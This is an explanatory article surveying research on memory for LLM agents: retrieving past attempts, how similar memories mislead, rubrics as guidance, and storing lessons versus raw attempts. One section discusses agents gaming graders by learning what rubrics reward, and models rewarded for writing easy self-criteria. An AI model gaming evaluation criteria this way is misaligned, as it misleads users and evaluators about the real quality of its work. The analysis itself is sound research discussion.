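Synapse, an earlier system that retrieves similar attempts, helped DeepSeek but hurt GPT-4o mini. LifeMem's skills helped in all four cases, and adding past attempts to them made little or no further difference. The samples are small (100 claims and 50 airline requests), so LifeMem's 6-point gains on the airline test amount to three requests each.

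### Why reranking and rewriting did worse

A search returns the notes that most resemble the query, but these may not help with the new task. Kim and colleagues tried two ways of using a language model to address this. In reranking, the model chose three notes from 20 retrieved candidates. In rewriting, it adapted the retrieved notes to the new task, as ReMe, a memory framework by Cao and colleagues (2025), also does.

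Reranking and rewriting the notes both beat having no memory but did worse than lookup by embedding similarity alone. The agent solved 58.4% of tasks without notes, 59.8% with reranking, 60.8% with rewriting and 63.0% with embedding similarity alone. Kim and colleagues suggest that a model can't easily predict at the start what will help many steps later. They didn't test this explanation, but it fits what they found in the successful cases. Advice about testing a fix doesn't look especially relevant to a bug in Django, so a model choosing from 20 candidates might pick a note about databases instead. Rewriting could also remove the general advice that made a note useful.

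The differences are small. Of roughly 290 tasks, plain lookup solved about six more than rewriting and nine more than reranking. However, Qiu and colleagues also found that reranking hurt. When they added a standard reranking model to Synapse, its average score fell from 39.2% to 37.3%, while a stronger embedding model raised it to 40.6%. They point out that such rerankers are trained to match search queries with documents, not to predict whether an old attempt will help with a new task.

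### How a similar memory can mislead

*Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a research task in which an agent had to audit the figures in a paper called *Unveiling Ruby*, including survey counts, approval rates and Cohen's kappa, a measure of how much two raters agree. The lookup returned a successful attempt at an earlier task on the same paper and code, but that task was to check whether the paper's account of its data processing matched the code.

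The agent reported the kappa values and noticed that some files were missing, but it didn't redo the approval arithmetic, check the rounding of a percentage or examine how a script converted its labels. It scored 0.333 out of 1. An embedding lookup is prone to confusing these two tasks because the paper's title and subject dominate both descriptions, which differ in only a few words.

Tan and colleagues present the case as an illustration and don't estimate how often this happens. They give no score for the same task without memory, so the retrieved example may have distracted the agent or just failed to help. Their wider results were mixed. On office tasks, retrieving past successes raised a small model's score from 37.0 to 54.8 for backend developers' work but lowered it from 38.3 to 32.7 for researchers' work.

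A memory can do clearer damage when it describes the opposite of what the agent needs. *STRATA* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports such a failure in ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of a science laboratory. In one group of tasks, the agent must find a living thing. An agent without memory solved these tasks. But Hermes, an open-source agent with built-in memory, retrieved a procedure for a similar-looking task with the opposite goal and followed it word for word. It scored −100 with one DeepSeek model and −80 with another. Across all 23 ScienceWorld tasks, Hermes averaged 48.3 and 55.8 with the two models, while the agent without memory averaged 75.7 and 80.6.

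Zhu and colleagues designed STRATA to look beyond the general subject of a memory. It labels each memory with tags for the app, the operation (such as "heat" or "delete") and the object. It then scores the memory against a new task by

$$s = 0.40\,c + 0.25\,g + 0.30\,J + 0.05\,\ell.$$

Here $c$ is the embedding similarity between the task and the description of what the memory does, and $g$ is the similarity between the task and the description of when the memory applies. $J$ is the number of tags the task and memory share divided by the number of distinct tags across both, and $\ell$ measures how many words they share. If no memory scores at least 0.35, the agent gets none.

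Suppose the task is to cool tin until it solidifies, and the bank holds a procedure for heating tin until it melts. The texts are alike, so let $c = 0.9$, $g = 0.8$ and $\ell = 0.5$. The tags "cool, tin" and "heat, tin" share one of three distinct tags, so $J = 1/3$ and the score is 0.36 + 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.025 = 0.685. With the same values for $c$, $g$ and $\ell$, a procedure for cooling tin would score 0.885. The right procedure would rank first because of its tags, but the wrong one is well above the 0.35 threshold and could enter the prompt too.

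STRATA therefore adds contrast links between memories with opposite operations. When the lookup retrieves one, it also retrieves the other, with a warning not to confuse the two. The links raised STRATA's ScienceWorld score from 78.7, about the same as having no memory, to 96.7, and its score on simulated household tasks from 89.5 to 98.6. On web browsing tasks, which contain few opposites, the gain was only 1.8 points.

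These results support the idea, but they don't show that it would have prevented Hermes's failure. Zhu and colleagues tested the links only inside STRATA. They also supplied the two pairs of opposites themselves (heat/cool and create/delete), and neither pair describes finding a living thing.

A memory with the right goal and method can still mislead an agent if the environment has changed. In *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents ten successful past attempts for each of 134 simulated household tasks. Success rates fell from 72.4% to 20.1% for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, from 87.3% to 69.4% for a 72-billion-parameter version, and from 78.4% to 59.7% for GPT-5.4 mini.

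The old attempts used outdated wording for some commands, and the agents copied it. Correcting this wording, which changed only 19 of 877 lines, raised the two Qwen models to 82.1% and 88.1%. Cutting the memories from about 15,400 tokens to 2,000 without correcting them raised the smaller model only to 23.1%, so length wasn't its main problem. Length mattered more for the larger model, which recovered to 80.6% after the same cut.

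Unedited attempts raised the smaller model's success rate from 72.4% to 79.9% when the memories were fresh and used current commands. A memory bank could guard against outdated commands by recording which version of a tool each entry used, since neither the similarity score nor the entry's past success would reveal that the tool had changed.

General advice can also cause failures. Kim and colleagues examined tasks that their agent solved without notes but failed with them. In some, the agent applied a routine from one programming language to another where it didn't work. In others, it followed advice to test its own work, but its checks were superficial and it passed them while overlooking the official requirements. Advice about testing was also among the most useful that carried over, so a lesson that helps on one task can create false confidence on another.

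### Ranking notes by their past results

A system can judge a note by its similarity to the new question before any agent has used the note. Once agents have used it on several tasks, the system can also consider how those tasks turned out. *XferAgent* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026) combines similarity with these outcomes. The paper tests its system on GAIA, whose questions require web searches, documents and several steps of reasoning. Every method built its memory from 165 separate questions and kept it fixed for the 301 test questions.

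| Memory method | GPT-5.6 Luna | Qwen3-Next-80B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.17% | 27.57% |
| XferAgent | 52.16% | 29.57% |
| ExpGraph | 47.51% | 27.24% |
| Agent KB | 46.51% | 28.90% |
| ReasoningBank | 46.18% | 26.91% |
| Mem0 | 44.85% | 25.91% |
| LightMem | 41.86% | 21.59% |

With GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, all five competing methods did worse than the agent without memory. With the weaker Qwen model, only XferAgent and Agent KB did better than that baseline.

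XferAgent keeps each agent's own experience and a pool shared by several agents. It starts from the entries closest to the new question and follows links to related ones, so it can find an entry that doesn't itself resemble the question. It then estimates each entry's record as

$$u = \frac{z + \kappa u_0}{n + \kappa},$$

where $n$ is the number of tasks on which an agent had the entry in its prompt, $z$ is the total score on those tasks, and $u_0$ is a starting estimate that counts as much as $\kappa$ tasks. With $u_0 = 0.5$ and $\kappa = 2$, an entry that accompanied three successes in four tasks gets (3 + 1) / (4 + 2) = 0.67. One that accompanied a success in its only task gets (1 + 1) / (1 + 2), which is also 0.67, although its raw success rate is 100%. The correction stops an entry with one lucky success from going straight to the top. The final ranking on GAIA gives similarity a weight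 of 60% and the record 40%, with a bonus for entries that agents have seldom used.

Ranking by results is a plausible reason for XferAgent's lead. Without it, accuracy with GPT-5.6 Luna fell to 48.17%, the same as without memory. Accuracy fell further, to 46.84%, when the shared entries no longer had to form a connected group. It also fell to 46.84% when the agent could use only its own experience, but was 50.83% with only shared experience. Access to other agents' experience seems to have mattered too.

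Results on other tests make the explanation less certain. ExpGraph also takes past usefulness into account, yet it scored below the agent without memory. The tested version of Agent KB used no record of past results, but it completed 88.3% of 274 household tasks, only one task fewer than XferAgent (88.7%). An agent without memory completed 84.7%.

The lead on GAIA is also small enough to be luck. It is 12 questions out of 301, or 4 percentage points, and the standard error of the difference would also be about 4 points if the two runs were independent. In a separate test on 45 questions, accuracy varied between 46.7% and 57.8% even though the two settings the researchers changed turned out not to affect which entries the agent received.

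An entry's record of successes and failures is also an imperfect guide to its value. An entry that is often retrieved for easy questions will accompany many successes it didn't cause, and a useful warning retrieved for hard questions will accompany many failures. Still, the record provides information that the entry's text can't, and a system can collect it whenever it learns how a task turned out.

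### Which similarities predict usefulness

The most direct evidence comes from removing parts of STRATA's similarity score. With all four parts, STRATA averaged 75.3 across five sets of tasks. Removing the tags for app, operation and object lowered the average to 60.9, while removing any one of the other three parts lowered it by 2.5 to 3.7 points. With only the description of what a memory does, which is closest to an ordinary embedding lookup, STRATA averaged 59.3. STRATA also uses this score to merge and group its memories, so some of the loss arose before the lookup.

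Old attempts are therefore most useful when the new task requires the agent to do something similar. An old attempt is a good guide when the new task calls for the same operation in the same direction and the tools still accept the same commands. If these conditions aren't met, a shared topic or object is a weak guide, as the audit of *Unveiling Ruby* suggests. Past success isn't enough either, since every attempt that misled the household agents had succeeded when it was recorded.

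Some lessons carry over even between tasks that aren't closely matched. Habits such as inspecting files first or testing a change transferred between very different coding tasks, and the AppWorld agent learned how its apps worked even from random attempts. The more specific a note's instructions, the more closely the new task must match the old one for an agent to follow them safely.

By this standard, the Eastmere notes are a better match for the question about Northwick's air than for one about how Eastmere's council chose which streets to include. An ordinary embedding lookup might well rank the two questions in the opposite order.

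## What do rubrics add when the agent reads them?

A reflection on the faulty Eastmere answer might advise the agent to look up injury counts in neighbouring towns. A rubric would list a comparison with other towns as one feature of a good answer and leave the agent to work out how to make it. Unlike free-form feedback, a rubric has separate criteria that a marker can check one at a time, as Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) note in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of rubrics for language models.

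### Four rubrics for one question

Plans, scoring rubrics and reflection rubrics all share this format, as do the marking criteria that come with a benchmark.

| Rubric | Who writes it, and when | Who reads it | What it might contain for Eastmere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | The agent, before it starts | The agent, during the same attempt | "Gives injury counts from before and after January 2020. Cites an official source." |
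| Scoring rubric | An LLM judge, when it marks the answer | The judge | "Supports each figure with a source. Considers other causes. Is no more confident than the evidence allows." |
| Reflection rubric | The agent or another model, after an attempt | The agent, on a later attempt | "Compares Eastmere with towns that kept their limits. Does not rely on the council's press release alone." |
| Benchmark rubric | Experts, when they build the test | The grader only | "Reports that injuries in neighbouring towns fell by about 28% (+6). Mentions the lockdowns (+4). Credits the new limit with the whole 30% fall (−5)." |

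The faulty answer meets every criterion in the plan, because the agent wrote the plan before it knew what could go wrong. The reflection rubric lists the actual faults, but someone had to notice them first. The benchmark rubric reveals part of the answer, so the test's designers withhold it from the agent.

A grader usually adds the points for every criterion the answer meets and divides the sum by the rubric's total positive points. The faulty answer would score −5/10, or −0.5. An answer that met both positive criteria and avoided the negative one would score 1.

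### Knowing the criteria and meeting them

A rubric describes a good result but, unlike a past solution, doesn't show how to reach it, so it gives the agent no faulty draft to imitate. It also leaves out practical details, such as where to find the figures or which search failed last time. For example, an agent may know from the rubric that it needs a comparison town and still fail to find one.

Models can also fail to meet criteria they have just written. In *Think-with-Rubrics*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write a rubric and then an answer. After initial training on 5,000 examples, its answers met only about 59% of its own criteria (weighted by importance) on one instruction-following test and 60% on another. Reinforcement learning raised these figures to 69% and 78%.

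The reward in that second stage came from a model that checked the answer against the rubric the agent had written, reference criteria from a dataset, or both. Yu and colleagues compared the results with those of models that wrote either ordinary reasoning or nothing before the answer.

| What the model wrote first | Criteria behind the reward | Average score on three tests |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Reference | 53.9 |
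| Ordinary reasoning | Reference | 54.0 |
| A rubric | Reference | 56.8 |
| A rubric | Its own | 57.2 |
| A rubric | Both | 57.9 |

Writing a rubric instead of ordinary reasoning added 2.8 points when the reward stayed the same. Also rewarding the model for following its own criteria added another 1.1 points. The rubrics averaged 231 tokens, compared with 401 for the reasoning.

Rewarding a model for meeting its own criteria gives it an incentive to write easy ones, so the researchers also rewarded it for writing roughly ten criteria. When they removed this second reward, the average number of criteria on a set of open-ended tasks fell from 8.3 to 4.5, and the share of the experts' criteria that the answers met fell from 50.1% to 45.6%.

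A rubric that helps the model that wrote it may be less useful to another model. Yu and colleagues gave the rubrics to a separate judge and had it pick the best of several answers. The judge was right 71.3% of the time with rubrics from the untrained model, but only 68.1% with rubrics from the model that had learned solely from its own criteria. This matters when several agents share a memory bank, because a model may read rubrics that another model wrote.

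### How good do the criteria have to be?

A rubric for the final report gives a research agent little help in choosing its next search. *Co-ReAct* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains a model to write a new rubric before every tool call, based on the question and everything the agent has found so far. The agent reads the rubric and proposes an action. Another model checks the action against the rubric, and if the action falls short, the agent can revise it once.

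In one example, an agent had to explain how DepthCrafter, a system that estimates depth in videos, differs from earlier systems. The agent first proposed another search, which would have returned only short extracts. The rubric required opening the original paper, so this proposal failed. The agent then opened the paper and learned that DepthCrafter adapts an existing video model. Without rubrics, the agent wrongly answered that DepthCrafter's developers had trained it from scratch.

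To train the rubric writer, Kang and colleagues collected 29,866 decision points from research tasks, each with four possible next actions. Three commercial models ranked the actions, and the researchers combined their rankings into one. A rubric earned a high reward if scoring the actions by its criteria produced a similar ranking. The main part of the reward was

$$r = \frac{\rho + 1}{2}, \qquad \rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{4(4^2 - 1)},$$

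where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of action $i$. If the rubric swaps the best two actions and gets the others right, the squared differences add up to 2, so $\rho = 0.8$ and the reward is 0.9. A completely reversed ranking earns 0. A rubric that sounds sensible but can't tell good actions from bad ones therefore earns about 0.5 on average, no better than chance.

On a test of scientific questions, an agent using the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 72.8 without rubrics. With rubrics from an untrained writer, it scored 72.4, even with the checking step. Rubrics from a trained writer raised the score to 74.1, or 74.8 with the check. Kang and colleagues conclude that poor rubrics mislead the agent, but a loss this small on about 100 questions could easily be chance. It is safer to conclude that the untrained writer's rubrics didn't help.

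Self-Refine, in which the agent criticises and revises its own steps without a trained rubric, came close with 74.2. The rubrics had a clearer advantage with a 14-billion-parameter agent, which scored 76.1 with them, 74.2 with Self-Refine and 72.7 with no help. Stronger models may not need a specially trained rubric writer. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote its own rubrics from a prompt alone and improved its score on a report-writing benchmark by 4.4%.

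Another way to find good criteria is to check which ones correct answers tend to meet. In *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics*, Sheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) had one model both solve mathematics problems and write rubrics for the reasoning. The model writes each rubric after reading the problem and one attempt at it. When one attempt miscounted the years whose digits are consecutive numbers, the model wrote a criterion that took off points for listing cases by hand instead of using a formula.

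The training process keeps a criterion only if some attempts at the problem meet it and others don't, and meeting it has a correlation above 0.2 with answering correctly. This is a low threshold. If four of eight attempts are correct, and two of the correct attempts and one of the wrong ones meet a criterion, the correlation is 0.26 and the criterion passes, although a difference of one attempt could easily be luck. The model also earns a reward based on the share of its criteria that pass, and its criteria became better predictors of correct answers during training.

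Sheng and colleagues then put such rubrics into Qwen3-8B's prompt as hints. Its accuracy improved, and on competition mathematics problems the best of 16 answers improved even more. The rubric writer works from an attempt at the same problem, so part of the benefit may come from what that attempt revealed rather than from having criteria. A comparison with a plain first try can't separate the two effects.

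*EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) warns the model in the prompt that the rubrics "may be incomplete, noisy, or wrong". The prompt instructs the model to first draft the answer it would normally give, then use the rubric as an optional check and ignore any criterion that conflicts with medical evidence.

Ding and colleagues tested these prompts on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with marking criteria written by physicians. With rubrics from their trained writer, a 4-billion-parameter model earned 27.9% of the available points and an 8-billion-parameter model earned 44.8%. The untrained baselines earned 26.3% and 43.6%, but it's unclear from the paper whether they also read rubrics. Each result comes from a single run, and the researchers didn't test the prompt without its warning, so the small gains are little evidence of whether the warning helps.

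### Showing the criteria, then taking them away

An agent that always has a rubric in its prompt may come to depend on it. *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes RuscaRL, a training method first released in August 2025 that shows rubric criteria to the model early in training and then removes them. The method is meant for models that rarely produce a good answer unaided and so have little to learn from.

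For each training question, the model writes a group of answers and sees a different number of criteria each time. With eight answers and the settings that worked best, the share of criteria shown for answer $i$ is

$$\lambda_i(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{125(t - 0.2)}} \times \frac{8 - i}{7},$$

where $t$ runs from 0 at the start of training to 1 at the end. If a question has 14 criteria, the model at first sees all 14 for one answer, 12 for the next, and so on down to none. When training is 20% complete, these numbers have halved. By 25%, the model sees no criteria at all.

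A judge scores every answer against the full rubric. The training step then treats each answer as if the model had written it from the question alone, so the model learns to produce such answers without help.

Zhou and colleagues tested this on 500 HealthBench questions with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| None | 23.4 |
| All criteria in the prompt throughout training | 36.8 |
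| Criteria used only to mark answers | 52.0 |
| Criteria used to mark answers, and shown early in training | 56.4 |

Most of the improvement came from scoring answers against the criteria. Showing the model the criteria early in training added 4.4 points. Keeping them in the prompt throughout training worked much worse than never showing them. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the model relying too heavily on the guidance.

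The method didn't work as well when Ding and colleagues ran it on newer Qwen3 models. On 1,000 hard HealthBench questions, the 4-billion-parameter model fell from 22.5% to 18.9% of the available points, and the 8-billion-parameter model fell from 25.9% to 14.2%. These results cast doubt on how widely the original result applies, but they don't refute it, because the models, training set-up and test questions all differed.

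### Building a rubric from one piece of feedback

Experts won't have written criteria for most of the work people give an agent, but a user may comment on the result. Tan and colleagues studied agents that get one piece of feedback per task from a simulated user. A fixed copy of the original model reads the task, the attempt and the feedback, then writes a rubric covering errors, unmet requirements and the user's preferences.

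When the computer is free, the agent makes seven more attempts from a saved copy of the starting files, without seeing the feedback or the rubric. The fixed model scores each attempt against the rubric three times and keeps the median, and training adjusts the agent's weights to favour the better attempts. The scores tended to be too high, but training compares the seven attempts only with one another, so an equal increase in all seven scores does no harm.

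On 200 new research tasks, a small Gemma model scored 21.3 before training, 37.0 after learning from the user's scores alone, and 41.2 after learning from its own rubrics. On office tasks, the corresponding scores were 40.2, 44.5 and 46.8. Rubrics written from the task description alone gave worse results on the research tasks. Agents trained briefly with the method beat both the untrained agent and agents whose rubrics ignored the feedback, even when 80% of the feedback was misleading.

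One comment can therefore be enough for a model to write criteria that separate better attempts from worse ones. The agent never read these rubrics, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would also help in its prompt.

### Better work, or better knowledge of the test?

If a stored rubric comes from the grader, an agent that reads it knows what earns points. For example, if the Eastmere grader rewards any mention of the lockdowns, the agent could add a sentence about them without checking whether traffic fell. That would raise its score without making its answer more reliable. The problem is smaller when the criteria closely describe good work, because the agent can then score well only by doing what a user wants.

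When Ding and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter model on HealthBench's own criteria, its share of the available points rose from 22.5% to 27.8%, but its general quality fell. On MT-Bench, a general conversation test marked out of 10, its first replies dropped from 7.8 to 6.0 and its second replies from 6.8 to 4.0. Training on fixed criteria changes a model more than reading them does, but the same incentive to satisfy the criteria applies when an agent reads them.

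Withholding the criteria for the test questions, the usual safeguard, stops an agent from copying the answer out of the rubric, but the agent can still learn what the grader tends to reward. Ding and colleagues trained their rubric writer partly by rewarding it for resembling HealthBench's criteria on 4,000 training questions, and they used the same DeepSeek model as the grader in training and testing. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, the simulated user reads the hidden rubric before giving feedback, so parts of it can reach the agent's own rubric through that feedback. Real users also reveal their preferences through feedback, and an assistant should learn them, but the resulting score then measures how well it satisfies that particular user.

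A different grader gives more protection if it doesn't share the first one's biases. Kang and colleagues used models from three companies to rank actions for training, but one was a Gemini model, and Gemini also graded both benchmarks. They acknowledge that LLM judges can favour longer answers, a bias that models from different companies may share.

In *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026), Lyu, Li and colleagues use real outcomes to train an agent to write better rubrics. The agent splits a task into parts and hands each part to a copy of itself. It must write the rubric for a part before the copy starts and can't change it afterwards, so it can't tailor the criteria to the result. Training rewards rubrics that score successful attempts above failed ones, with success judged by a program or a separate model. This protects against criteria that merely sound good, although any error in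 judging success would still carry over to the rubrics. Agents trained this way beat earlier methods by an average of 5.4 points on one text-based game benchmark and 13.1 on another.

The most convincing check is a test unconnected to the source of the rubrics. Tan and colleagues' research agent gained 19.9 points on new tasks from their own testbed, but only 3.2 on an outside research benchmark (from 35.4 to 38.6). On office work, the gain was 6.6 points on their own tasks and about 4 on each of two outside benchmarks. The improvement therefore extends beyond the original grader, but much of the gain on research tasks seems specific to the testbed.

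Yu and colleagues' experiment largely avoids the problem on IFEval, where programs check whether an answer follows instructions such as a word limit. With the same reward, writing a rubric first instead of reasoning in the ordinary way raised the score from 59.7% to 64.9%.

### Fresh rubrics and stored ones

In these experiments, either the criteria came with the question or a model wrote new ones for it. None of the experiments retrieved a rubric from a different past question. RubricEM, a system that retrieves notes for both repeated and similar questions, stores reflection rubrics for later use, but there is little direct evidence about how well rubrics carry over from one question to another.

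Any stored note has to suit the new question, but a poorly matched rubric may do more harm than other poorly matched notes because its criteria look like requirements. An agent using the Eastmere rubric for the question about Northwick's air might spend time looking for irrelevant injury figures, then treat the answer as complete without considering the weather. Adding a warning like the one in Ding and colleagues' prompt to retrieved rubrics would be sensible, but it wouldn't supply the missing weather criterion.

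## Should memory hold raw attempts or lessons drawn from them?

A memory bank can store the whole Eastmere attempt or only the lessons drawn from it, such as checking places that did not adopt a policy. Designers who store lessons must also decide whether to leave each one as the model first wrote it or have a model merge and rewrite them as new attempts come in. Much of the disagreement between papers is about this rewriting, although they often present it as a choice between attempts and lessons.

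### The case for lessons

A lesson can leave out details specific to one attempt. Jayaram and colleagues describe an assistant on an IBM platform that tried to submit an expense claim before converting the receipt from HEIC, an image format, and had to submit it again. The system turned this attempt into a guideline to convert receipts in unsupported formats first. When another employee's receipt arrived as a TIFF file, the assistant converted it and submitted the claim once. The raw record contained the same information, but it also included an employee number, a café and a premature submission that the agent might have copied.

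Lessons can also state what an attempt leaves implicit. *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (Fang, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that empties a shopping cart by removing one item at a time. The attempt succeeds, so an agent that saw it as an example might well repeat the slow method. A model that analyses the attempt can write a tip that the shop has a single command for emptying the cart. With such tips, the paper's agent solved all versions of a scenario up to 14.3 points more often on AppWorld, the benchmark of simulated everyday apps.

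Other systems look for routines that many attempts share. *Agent Workflow Memory* (2024) extracts workflows from completed web tasks and adds them to a text memory that already documents basic actions such as clicking and typing. *Auto-Dreamer* (2026) points out that such a library stays small because it grows with the variety of workflows, not the number of attempts.

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) also learns from failures. After each task, an LLM judge decides whether the attempt succeeded, without seeing a correct answer. The model then writes several lessons, drawing strategies from successes and warnings from failures. Each lesson has a title, a one-sentence description and the advice. The system adds the lessons to the bank without merging or editing them, and retrieves them by how similar the new question is to past ones.

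The ReasoningBank paper tests its method on more than 680 tasks from WebArena, in which an agent operates a shop, a forum and other websites. It compares the method with Synapse, which retrieves raw attempts, and with Agent Workflow Memory.

| Model | No memory | Raw attempts (Synapse) | Workflows | Lessons (ReasoningBank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5% | 42.1% | 44.1% | 48.8% |
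| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 47.7% | 47.6% | 53.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7% | 42.6% | 40.8% | 46.3% |

ReasoningBank also beat raw attempts at repairing software, by 3.4 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 4.0 with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

ReasoningBank led on the shopping tasks even when it learned only from successes, as the other two systems do. It scored 46.5%, compared with 40.6% for Synapse's raw attempts and 44.4% for workflows. Adding failures raised ReasoningBank to 49.7% and Synapse to only 41.7%, while workflows fell to 42.2%. A written warning therefore seems to be a better use of a failed attempt than the attempt itself. The warnings don't require a perfect judge. The judge assessed 72.7% of the shopping attempts correctly, and simulated judges with 70% to 90% accuracy led to similar success rates.

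*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) presents ACE, a system that keeps its lessons in one long "playbook" included in the prompt. A model attempts a task, reviews the attempt to extract lessons, and turns these into short new entries. Ordinary software then adds them to the playbook without rewriting the old ones. Each entry has counts of how often the agent marked it as helpful or harmful, and the software uses embeddings to remove near-duplicates.

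The researchers designed ACE this way after seeing a problem with Dynamic Cheatsheet, an earlier method in which the model rewrote its whole memory after every task. When they ran it on AppWorld, the memory contained 18,282 tokens after 60 tasks, and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next update, the model cut the memory to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% that the agent achieved with no memory.

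With DeepSeek-V3.1, ACE raised the average of four AppWorld measures from 42.4% to 59.4%, while filling the prompt with worked examples raised it only to 46.0%. ACE had the correct outcomes of its practice tasks in that run, but it still reached 57.2% without them, because an AppWorld agent can see whether its code ran. An agent labelling figures in financial documents gets no such feedback. On a test of that task, ACE raised accuracy from 70.7% to 78.3% when it learned from correct answers, but only to 71.1% without them. When it built its playbook during the test itself, again without answers, accuracy fell to 67.3%.

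### The case for raw attempts

A raw attempt preserves the exact commands, their outputs and the conditions under which each step worked, so nobody has to guess in advance which details will matter.

*Memp* (Fang, Liang et al., 2025) compared raw attempts with "scripts", the general procedures that a model writes after reading those attempts. Its agents retrieved attempts, scripts or both for the simulated household tasks of ALFWorld.

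| Model | No memory | Scripts | Full attempts | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42.1% | 56.4% | 74.3% | 77.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 35.0% | 53.6% | 71.8% | 74.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 41.3% | 61.9% | 69.6% | 77.2% |

On new tasks, full attempts beat scripts by 8 to 18 points, although the paper's text describes scripts as generalising better. Scripts did help when the agent also had full attempts. Both forms hurt GPT-4o when it planned trips, lowering its score for meeting strict requirements from 12.9 to 8.3 with full attempts and to 5.5 with scripts.

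Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*. ACE, Agent Workflow Memory and Dynamic Cheatsheet turned a pool of past attempts into lessons, while other agents read a separate summary of each attempt from the same pool. The table shows success rates on 48 ALFWorld tasks.

| What the agent read | GPT-5.4 mini | GPT-5 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
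|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% | 52% | 79% |
| All attempts | 90% | 81% | 92% |
| 64 attempts | 92% | 81% | 85% |
| 16 attempts | 77% | 67% | 73% |
| ACE, with true outcomes | 85% | 56% | 83% |
| ACE, without them | 79% | 60% | 73% |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 65% | 48% | 81% |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | 58% | 50% | 81% |

Every lesson-based method did worse than the full set of attempts. The researchers repeated most of the comparison four times for GPT-5.4 mini, which averaged 91.1% with all attempts, 75.3% with ACE and 69.0% with workflows. They didn't repeat the version of ACE that knew the true outcomes. It scored five points lower than the full set of attempts, a difference of two or three tasks that could be luck.

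For the ALFWorld data, GPT-5.4 rewrote each of these attempts as a description of the situation, a cleaned-up trajectory and some strategic guidelines. The winning memory therefore contained lessons too, but it differed in keeping each lesson with the attempt it came from.

Lessons also became less useful as they drew on more attempts. On WebShop, the simulated shop, an agent scored 0.64 with workflows drawn from 8 attempts and 0.20 with workflows drawn from 128, the same as with no memory. One workflow encouraged the agent to keep clicking through pages of results instead of buying, and removing that workflow alone raised the success rate. Adding more raw attempts did not cause a similar drop in scores.

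### How rewriting spoils good lessons

To study rewriting more closely, Zhang, Lin and colleagues generated puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI. Each puzzle shows pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then write a program that applies it. The six types of puzzle differ in which objects the rule affects, such as only the largest ones or only those inside a frame.

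The researchers took 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory. They then showed it the same puzzles one at a time, with correct solutions, and had it update its lessons after each one. After ten rounds, it solved only 10 of the 19 (52.6%). When it instead wrote its lessons from all 19 puzzles in one pass, it stayed at or near 100%. (The paper's abstract gives 54% as the share of puzzles that GPT-5.4 failed, but the main text and figure show roughly that share solved.)

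Across ten repeats of the experiment, however, GPT-5.4 averaged 55.8% with step-by-step updates and 70.0% with lessons written in one pass, so writing everything at once doesn't reliably prevent the damage. The starting score of 100% overstates how well the agent does without memory, because the researchers chose puzzles that GPT-5.4 had already solved, and it may have solved some by luck.

A larger, more convincing test used 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 solved at least half the time without memory. Its average fell from 58.5% with no memory to 55.1% after one round of memory updates and 38.5% after ten. The way the researchers picked the puzzles could explain the first drop but not the second, because the puzzles were the same in both rounds.

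In one run, memory held a single lesson after ten rounds over the 19 puzzles. The lesson was to treat the largest object as a frame, erase the frame and everything outside it, and hollow out whatever was inside. GPT-5.4 then tried a new puzzle whose rule was to erase every object of one colour. Without memory, it wrote a short program that passed all ten tests. With the lesson, it treated the coloured shape as a frame, found nothing inside, produced an empty grid and failed all ten.

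Part of the problem is misgrouping, where the model draws one lesson from cases that don't belong together. GPT-5.4 could tell the six types of puzzle apart when it was free to keep solved puzzles as they were, though it went through 568 examples before its store covered all six. When it had to write lessons after every eight examples, it often merged different types.

Rewriting can also remove the conditions under which a lesson applies. In ALFWorld, the more often a model condensed its lessons about putting an object somewhere, the more those lessons interfered with tasks in which the agent had to clean the object first. Jayaram and colleagues found a similar fault in a guideline drawn from many attempts, which was to keep requesting pages of results until one came back with fewer items than the page limit. That works only if the agent knows the limit. The agent assumed 20 when the default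 was 5, so it received five items and stopped. The researchers changed the guideline by hand so that the agent sets the limit itself and continues until a page comes back empty.

Lessons can also overfit. When all the puzzles were of one type, the agent's score stayed stable on exact repeats but collapsed on simple variants. The model had recorded surface features of the examples instead of the method they shared. Testing such a memory only on old questions would not reveal this problem.

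### Which step does the damage

Zhang, Lin and colleagues then varied what GPT-5.4 could do when it updated its lessons. In each condition, it learned from 400 solved puzzles, one at a time, before being tested on 50 new puzzles of the same six types. Without memory, it averaged 38.6%.

| What the model could do at each update | Accuracy on new puzzles |
|---|---|
| Add, edit and delete lessons | 43.2% |
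| Only add lessons | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons, but not edit them | 64.0% |
| Only add lessons, without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
| Keep the solved puzzles and write no lessons | 76.6% |

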